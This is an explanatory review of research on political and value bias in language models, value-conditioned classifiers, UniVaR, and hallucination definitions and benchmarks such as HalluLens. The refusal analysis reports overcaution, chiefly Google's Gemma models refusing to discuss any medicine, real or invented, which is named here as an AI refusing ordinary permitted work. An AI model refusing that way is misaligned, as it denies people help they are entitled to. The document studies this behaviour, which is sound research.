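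Changing only the introduction to the prompt could move a base model (one not trained to follow instructions) across the political spectrum. Llama-2 7B scored as moderately left-wing when asked to "give your opinion" and strongly right-wing when asked to "please respond". Instruction-tuned models were more consistent and leaned left, though GPT-3.5 still varied a lot. Results also depended on the questionnaire, and the Political Compass Test exaggerated GPT-3.5's bias. GPT-3.5 agreed both that people who refuse work should not expect society's support and that government should do more to provide for everyone.

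Some researchers still favor questionnaires. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the Political Compass Test as a consistent basis for large comparisons, citing evidence that models lean the same way on different tests, but concedes that fixed options don't capture open-ended reasoning. The consistent lean is compatible with Faulborn and colleagues' finding that the direction of bias in instruction-tuned models was more stable than its size.

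The headline method avoids the problem of forced answers because models write freely instead of rating statements, but it does much less to reduce the effect of prompt wording. Averaging a thousand headlines per topic evens out random variation between a model's outputs, but they all come from the same prompt, so any effect of that prompt remains. Faulborn and colleagues checked their automatic stance labels against 264 answers labelled by hand, while Bang and colleagues described no such check. Still, both teams found a general lean to the left in instruction-tuned models using very different tests, which makes the overall direction more believable than any single percentage in the table above.

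### Judging by a stated value

All these measures need some idea of neutrality. *Enabling Classifiers to Make Judgements Explicitly Aligned with Human Values* (Bang, Yu and colleagues, 2022) avoids the need for one by using a sexism detector that receives a text together with a written value and judges the text by that value. An ordinary sexism detector instead learns a fixed definition of sexism from its training labels.

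A text that stereotypes women's roles counts as sexist under the value "Men and women are equally capable for any role", but as non-sexist under the counter-value that biological differences make some roles more suitable for women. If the value has nothing to do with the text, the right answer is "not applicable". The team wrote one value and one counter-value for each of 19 categories of sexism.

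No training data existed for this task, so they used OPT-175B, a large Meta model, to generate texts matching each value, then fine-tuned much smaller models on those texts. The best of these, based on BART, had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 74.36%, compared with 58.80% for the best rival method. OPT-175B scored only 54.78% when it judged the texts itself, which suggests that it was better at producing examples than at applying the values.

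However, a classifier could do well on the test by memorizing which of the 38 statements were counter-values and checking whether the topic matched. This worked because every test text came from a collection of sexist content, and the correct label was always "sexist" for a relevant value and "non-sexist" for a relevant counter-value. When Bang and colleagues held three categories out of training, the BART model's F1 score on them fell to 55.94%. It still beat the rival methods, but users could not rely on it to apply new values they wrote.

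Bang and colleagues argued that society, ethicists and social scientists should define the values, and engineers should only build the system that applies them. Writing the value down makes the standard visible and open to challenge. But engineers still influence the outcome, since they choose the training examples that teach the model what each value implies. When human judges checked the generated texts about internalized sexism, they found only 25% both relevant and sexist.

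### UniVaR and the map of values

Surveys can test which values a model expresses when nobody gives it one, but they cover only a limited number of dimensions. In *High-Dimension Human Value Representation in Large Language Models* (2025), Cahyawijaya, Chen and colleagues tried to learn a richer description from models' answers. Bang was one of five equal contributors. Their system, UniVaR, turns questions and answers into an embedding meant to reflect values rather than wording.

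The team started with 87 values from existing research, such as individualism versus collectivism, and used LLMs to write questions about them, such as whether you would put your own needs or your community's first. After checking and paraphrasing, they had 21,480 questions, which they translated into 25 languages. They collected answers from 15 models, eight of them for training, and translated non-English answers back into English so that UniVaR could not simply recognize the language. They ended up with about a million question-answer pairs for training.

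UniVaR has no labels for which values an answer expresses. Cahyawijaya and colleagues instead assumed that each model has its own set of values in each language, so ChatGPT in English and ChatGPT in Chinese count as two sources. Training takes two samples of answers from the same source and pulls their embeddings together, while pushing apart samples from different sources. For a batch of $B$ such pairs, with embeddings $Z_1^{(i)}$ and $Z_2^{(i)}$, the loss is

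$$L=-\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\log\frac{\exp\left(\mathrm{sim}(Z_1^{(i)},Z_2^{(i)})/\tau\right)}{\sum_{j=1}^{B}\exp\left(\mathrm{sim}(Z_1^{(i)},Z_2^{(j)})/\tau\right)}$$

The fraction is the correct match's share of the total similarity, and the constant $\tau$ controls how sharply the loss separates close matches from distant ones. In an invented example with two sources, the similarity divided by $\tau$ is 2 for the correct match and 0 for the wrong one, so the share is $e^2/(e^2+1)$, or about 0.88, and the loss is 0.13. If the two values were equal, the share would be 0.5 and the loss 0.69.

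Cahyawijaya and colleagues tested UniVaR by using it to identify which of 127 model-language combinations had produced answers to new questions. It was right 20.37% of the time, compared with 4.03% for the best ordinary embedding and 0.78% for random guessing. On questions unrelated to values, such as requests for computer code, its accuracy fell to about 2.6%. They took this as evidence that UniVaR captures little besides values.

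The evidence doesn't fully support that conclusion. UniVaR learned to tell sources apart by whatever their answers to value questions have in common, which could include a habit of hedging or traces of machine translation. These might be less noticeable in answers about code, which are also unlike anything UniVaR was trained on. The test shows that UniVaR doesn't recognize a model's style in every kind of answer, but it doesn't show that UniVaR relies on values to tell apart answers to value questions.

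The team also plotted the embeddings on a two-dimensional map. Answers in the same language from different models mostly clustered together. Chinese, Japanese and Korean were close together, as were German, French and Spanish, while English stood apart from the other European languages. Indonesian, Malay and Arabic were also close, which Cahyawijaya and colleagues attributed to shared Islamic values, since Arabic is unrelated to the other two languages.

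If two sets of answers are close together on the map, UniVaR represents them as similar. The map doesn't show which values they share, so readers have to check the answers themselves. In one example, ChatGPT emphasized freedom of choice when answering a question about vaccination in English, and social responsibility when answering in Chinese. ChatGPT's English and Chinese answers are far apart on the map, but a few chosen examples can't establish that distance always reflects a difference in values. Reducing so many dimensions to two also distorts some distances.

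UniVaR's map also does not show that a model shares the values of the people who speak a language. Its resemblance to maps of human cultures is suggestive, but it contains only model answers. Cahyawijaya and colleagues stated that UniVaR is not a benchmark of how well a model is aligned with human values. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) instead builds its map from people's answers to the World Values Survey, described in terms of ten basic values. It then places models on that map, so their positions can be compared directly with those of human groups. UniVaR can pick up differences that a ten-value scheme leaves out, but those differences are harder to interpret.

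## HalluLens and the definition of hallucination

By the time of the thesis, Bang had worked on two definitions of hallucination, first as a co-author of a survey and then as first author of the benchmark HalluLens. The definitions classify some sentences differently.

### The survey

*Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) reviews research on made-up content in summaries, translations, dialogue and other generated text. It defines hallucination as output that is nonsensical or unfaithful to the model's source text. Bang co-wrote the journal version with nine others.

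One of their examples is a news article that dates the approval of the first Ebola vaccine to 2019. If a summary gives the year as 2021, that is an intrinsic hallucination, because it contradicts the article. If a summary adds that China has started trials of a COVID-19 vaccine, that is an extrinsic hallucination, because the article neither supports nor contradicts it. Such additions can be true and useful as background.

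Ji and colleagues also distinguished faithfulness (consistency with the source) from factuality, which they took to mean agreement with world knowledge. This distinction needs a source text, and someone who just asks a chatbot a question doesn't provide one. Ji's group noted in the survey that research on question answering had no standard definition of hallucination yet and mostly treated world knowledge as the source, which makes hallucination the same as factual error.

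ChatGPT made it common to ask language models questions without giving them a source text. *A New Benchmark and Reverse Validation Method for Passage-level Hallucination Detection* (2023) describes how LLM researchers had come to use "hallucination" only for false or unverifiable statements. It focuses on extrinsic hallucination, citing the 2023 evaluation's finding that intrinsic hallucination was rare in ChatGPT.

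### A new reference point

*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), which Bang worked on during the FAIR internship, keeps the terms "extrinsic" and "intrinsic" hallucination but redefines them. An extrinsic hallucination is output inconsistent with the model's training data, and an intrinsic hallucination is output inconsistent with the model's input. Factuality is separate, because an answer can be wrong about things the model had no chance to learn.

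The main example in HalluLens is about the Summer Olympics. A model whose training data end in September 2023 names Tokyo as the host of the latest Games. This answer was wrong by December 2024, since Paris had hosted the 2024 Games, but HalluLens does not count it as a hallucination because it agrees with the training data.

Two other surveys from 2023 would classify this answer differently. Lei Huang and colleagues divided hallucinations into factuality hallucinations, which conflict with real-world facts, and faithfulness hallucinations, which conflict with the user's instructions, the context or the output's own logic. Yue Zhang and colleagues divided them into conflicts with the input, the context or facts. The table applies Huang's scheme to the Olympics examples.

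| Question | Answer | True? | HalluLens | Huang's scheme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When was the latest Summer Olympics? | 2021, in Tokyo | No | Not a hallucination | Factuality hallucination |
| When was the latest Summer Olympics? | The latest took place in Cape Town | No | Extrinsic hallucination | Factuality hallucination |
| According to this document (which places the 2024 Games on Mars), where were they? | Paris | Yes | Intrinsic hallucination | Faithfulness hallucination |

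Bang and colleagues argued that the distinction between hallucinations and outdated answers matters to developers because the remedies differ. Teaching a model to decline when it is unsure prevents hallucination but adds no knowledge, whereas giving it access to current documents corrects outdated facts. Users who get an outdated answer may not care about the distinction. The rival schemes are also easier for outsiders to apply, because they can check a fact but usually only the developer can check the training data. Usage remains unsettled, and a later survey, *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), presents the older intrinsic–extrinsic division alongside Huang's and notes that a factuality hallucination can be of either kind.

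The boundary between the new categories is also unclear. HalluLens counts output that the input doesn't support as intrinsic, so the summary's sentence about Chinese vaccine trials, extrinsic in the survey, becomes intrinsic. But Bang and colleagues also describe extrinsic hallucinations as ones that the input can neither support nor refute, so an invented addition to a summary could fit both categories.

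The definition is also lenient, because it does not count a claim as a hallucination if any part of the training data supports it. A model that repeats a conspiracy theory from web text in its training data is therefore wrong but not hallucinating.

### The case against TruthfulQA

This leniency is central to the paper's criticism of TruthfulQA, the 817-question test from which the 2023 ChatGPT evaluation took its main hallucination count. Bang and colleagues now argued that the test measures factuality rather than hallucination. A model that fails a TruthfulQA question has often learned a popular falsehood from its training data, so its answer is consistent with those data. The answers to some questions also change over time.

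They also found problems with the scoring. In the common multiple-choice version, a model's answer is the option it assigns the highest probability. When they tested Llama-3.1-405B, a large open model from Meta, more than 200 of the answers marked wrong could have been factually correct. One likely reason is that a model may assign more probability to an option written in its usual style, whether or not the option is true.

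Some of the official answers are doubtful. According to one, recreational cannabis is illegal in all Asian countries, but Thailand decriminalized cannabis for a time after the benchmark came out, and the question doesn't specify recreational use. Another is that nobody knows who said "Sometimes a cigar is just a cigar". Llama lost the point for a better answer, that people often attribute the line to Freud without solid evidence.

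These errors are good reasons to distrust TruthfulQA scores for any purpose. The argument that its questions don't test hallucination is weaker, because Bang and colleagues assumed that the falsehoods came from the training data without checking the data for them.

### Three new tests

HalluLens has three new tests of extrinsic hallucination. One of them, PreciseWikiQA, has 5,000 short questions, such as who played the flute on "Living in the Material World". To build it, Bang and colleagues sorted 44,754 good-quality Wikipedia pages into ten difficulty bins by harmonic centrality, a measure of how easily readers can reach a page by following links. They used this measure to estimate how often a topic comes up in training data. They then drew 500 pages from each bin and picked a random section of each page.

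Llama-3.1-70B then wrote a question that could be answered from the section alone and, in a separate step, the answer. The pipeline rejected answers longer than ten words and unanswerable questions. The tested model had to answer without seeing the section. Llama-3.1-70B then judged whether the model had refused and, if not, whether its answer was correct. Because an answer should exist, both incorrect and unverifiable responses counted as hallucinations.

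Human annotators checked a sample of 250 reference answers and found 97.2% correct. The judge was 96.67% accurate at recognizing refusals and 95.56% accurate at marking answers.

The pipeline can generate new questions for every evaluation, so developers can't train a model on the exact test. The hallucination rate still varied little, with an average standard deviation of about one percentage point across three runs. But the questions still come from the same Wikipedia pages, so a developer could train a model heavily on those pages and raise its score without improving it on other subjects.

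LongWiki has 250 prompts that need at least a paragraph in reply, 50 from each of the five easiest bins. Llama-3.1-405B splits each reply into separate claims, a search program retrieves the five most relevant Wikipedia passages for each claim, and the same Llama model decides whether they support it. If $S$ of a reply's $C$ claims have support, its scores are

$$P=\frac{S}{C},\qquad R=\min\left(\frac{S}{32},\,1\right)$$

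Precision is the share of claims with support. Recall compares the number of supported claims with a quota of 32, which stops models from scoring well with very short replies. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two. It can reward length too much, so precision is the better guide to hallucination. For example, a reply with ten claims, all supported, has an F1 score of 0.48, while one with 40 claims, only half of them supported, has an F1 score of 0.56.

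LongWiki's grading is also much less reliable. The automatic verdict matched human annotators on only 76.8% of 500 claims, and for 15.4% the search missed relevant evidence that people found on Wikipedia. Gaps of a few points between models are therefore weak evidence of a real difference.

NonExistentRefusal consists of questions about things that don't exist. For 8,000 of the questions, Bang and colleagues recombined words from real names of animals, plants, bacteria and medicines, producing names such as "Penapis lusitanica" for a species, and checked the results against databases. For another 1,950, language models invented businesses, events and products, and a web search confirmed that the names were unused. Models tend to recognize their own inventions, so the team rotated three models, with two proposing names and the third combining them.

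The false acceptance rate is the share of replies that treat the invented thing as real. The judge agreed with people on 94.77% of 440 replies. A low rate doesn't always show good judgment. Google's Gemma models scored 0% on invented medicines because they refused to discuss any medicine, real or not.

For intrinsic hallucination, HalluLens includes three existing tests:

- Vectara's HHEM leaderboard checks summaries of news articles.
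- ANAH 2.0 has questions that come with accurate reference documents.
- FaithEval uses documents that lack the answer, disagree with one another or contradict common knowledge.

Bang and colleagues did not generate new versions of these tests, because a language model that writes or grades the answers could itself misread the source. The summary test had become easy for large models by December 2024, when GPT-4o hallucinated in 1.5% of cases.

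### Refusing or guessing

Bang and colleagues ran the new tests on 13 models, all from 2024. The table shows six of the models. The first three columns of figures come from PreciseWikiQA, and the last is the average false acceptance rate for invented things.

| Model | Refused | Wrong when it answered | Correct, of all questions | Accepted invented things |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.09% | 48.37% | 8.73% | 13.18% |
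| Llama-3.1-405B | 56.77% | 26.84% | 31.62% | 6.88% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 20.01% | 50.19% | 39.84% | 40.82% |
| Claude-3-sonnet | 56.68% | 56.24% | 18.96% | 36.94% |
| GPT-4o | 4.13% | 45.15% | 52.59% | 42.31% |
| Mistral-Nemo | 1.05% | 75.50% | 24.24% | 83.49% |

Out of 100 questions, Llama-3.1-405B refused about 57, answered 32 correctly and got 12 wrong. GPT-4o refused 4, answered 53 correctly and got 43 wrong. GPT-4o gave 21 more correct answers but also 32 more wrong ones (all figures are rounded). Llama is the better choice if a wrong answer does more than about two-thirds as much harm as a correct one does good, which is probably true for medical questions but not for a pub quiz.

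Llama-3.1-405B refused most often on obscure topics, so the questions it attempted were easier on average, and its lower error rate doesn't show that it knew more. Refusing often doesn't guarantee a low error rate, though. Claude-3-sonnet refused almost exactly as often as Llama but was wrong in more than half of its answers, so it was much worse at choosing which questions to refuse.

Most models accepted invented species and medicines as real more often than invented businesses, events and products. GPT-4o accepted 65.89% of the recombined species and medicine names but only 18.74% of the other names. A Latin-sounding name follows the pattern of thousands of real species names, which may make it easier for a model to produce a confident description.

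### How close the tests come to the definition

HalluLens defines extrinsic hallucination as output that is inconsistent with the model's training data, but Bang and colleagues did not inspect any model's training data. They assumed that it includes Wikipedia and checked answers against Wikipedia. An answer that conflicts with Wikipedia but matches other text in the training data therefore counts as a hallucination in the test, though not under the definition.

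In practice, PreciseWikiQA is close to a factuality test with a fixed set of reference pages, dating from September 2023. It ranks models much like SimpleQA, an OpenAI factuality benchmark that takes about 80% of its questions from Wikipedia. But the fixed pages keep later events out of the test, and the false refusal rate shows when models avoid errors by declining to answer. A developer who could search a model's training data could test the definition more directly.

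Llama models also helped to write the questions, invent the names and grade the replies, while other Llama models were among those tested. This could favour the tested Llama models if the questions suit their knowledge or if the judge handles their phrasing better. When Bang and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with Claude as one of the three models inventing names, the ranking of the three tested models they compared did not change. This is some evidence against bias from the invented names, but the check did not cover the Wikipedia questions.

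In *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026) compared the grading with that of a second judge, a Qwen model, and found strong agreement on PreciseWikiQA and NonExistentRefusal. On LongWiki, the Qwen judge marked fewer replies as hallucinated but ranked the replies in much the same order. LongWiki is therefore more useful for comparing replies than for estimating how much models hallucinate.

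Their main aim was to find out whether a model's uncertainty reveals its hallucinations. They tested 46 uncertainty estimators, which use signals such as word probabilities or disagreement between repeated answers. For test data, they used the three new HalluLens tasks and RAGTruth, a set of replies in which people marked claims that the source did not support. They ran the tests on three small, older models: Mistral-7B and two versions of Llama 2.

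Most estimators were useful on PreciseWikiQA, but many were close to guessing on RAGTruth. For the larger Llama 2 model on RAGTruth, reply length predicted hallucination better than any estimator. The best estimators on one task were often not the best on another, so Agnimo and colleagues warned against using any of them as a universal hallucination detector. Their results support testing different kinds of hallucination separately, as HalluLens does, although the tasks also differ in length and in who labelled the replies.

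### Two meanings of "hallucination rate"

Newer benchmarks have not settled on one way to count. Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that tests commercial models, launched AA-Omniscience in November 2025 with 6,000 questions on 42 topics and a main score that penalizes wrong guesses. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, an October 2026 revision with a harder set of questions, the "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by all responses that are not correct, including partial answers and refusals. HalluLens divides wrong answers by attempted ones. With $C$ correct answers, $W$ wrong answers and $N$ refusals, and leaving out partial answers, the two rates are

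$$H_{\text{HalluLens}}=\frac{W}{C+W},\qquad H_{\text{AA}}=\frac{W}{W+N}$$

Applying both formulas to the same PreciseWikiQA results shows how much the choice matters:

| Model | Wrong answers ÷ attempts | Wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + refusals) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-405B | 27% | 17% |
| GPT-4o | 45% | 91% |

The HalluLens rate is the share of a model's answers that are wrong. The AA-Omniscience rate is how often a model guesses wrongly, instead of declining to answer, when it can't answer correctly. A model that answered 98 of 100 questions correctly and got the other two wrong would have a HalluLens rate of 2% and an AA-Omniscience rate of 100%.

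According to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a hallucination rate of 59% at its maximum effort setting in November 2026. This doesn't mean that 59% of its answers were wrong, and the model had the second-highest accuracy on the benchmark. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had a rate of 4%, so models from late 2026 still differed widely in how often they guessed. These figures can't be compared with the HalluLens scores because both the questions and the formula are different.

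### Predicting and expressing doubt

Bang also worked with Ji on ways to reduce hallucination. In *LLM Internal States Reveal Hallucination Risk Faced With a Query*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried to predict hallucinations before the model began to reply. They recorded the internal activity of Llama-2 7B as it finished reading a question and trained a small neural network to predict from this activity whether the model would hallucinate.

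The predictions were 84.32% accurate on average across 15 kinds of task and took about 0.05 seconds each. Asking the model whether it could answer was much less useful, because it nearly always answered yes. In a separate experiment, the method was about 80% accurate at distinguishing 2020 BBC headlines, which were probably in Llama's training data, from 2024 headlines, which could not have been.

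Ji and colleagues labelled a reply as sound or hallucinated only when three automatic measures agreed. Leaving out the mixed cases makes prediction easier than it would be in everyday use. The method also transferred poorly between tasks. A predictor trained on translation was only 37.5% accurate on question answering, so developers would need labelled examples for each type of task.

In 2025, Ji, Bang and other colleagues studied how models express doubt in their answers, in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*. They found that a single direction in a model's internal representations largely controls how much doubt its wording expresses, and that the expressed doubt matches the model's actual uncertainty only moderately well. By adjusting the expressed doubt as the model answered, they reduced confident hallucinations in short answers by about 30%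 on average. This gives users more warning that an answer may be wrong, though it doesn't supply the missing facts.
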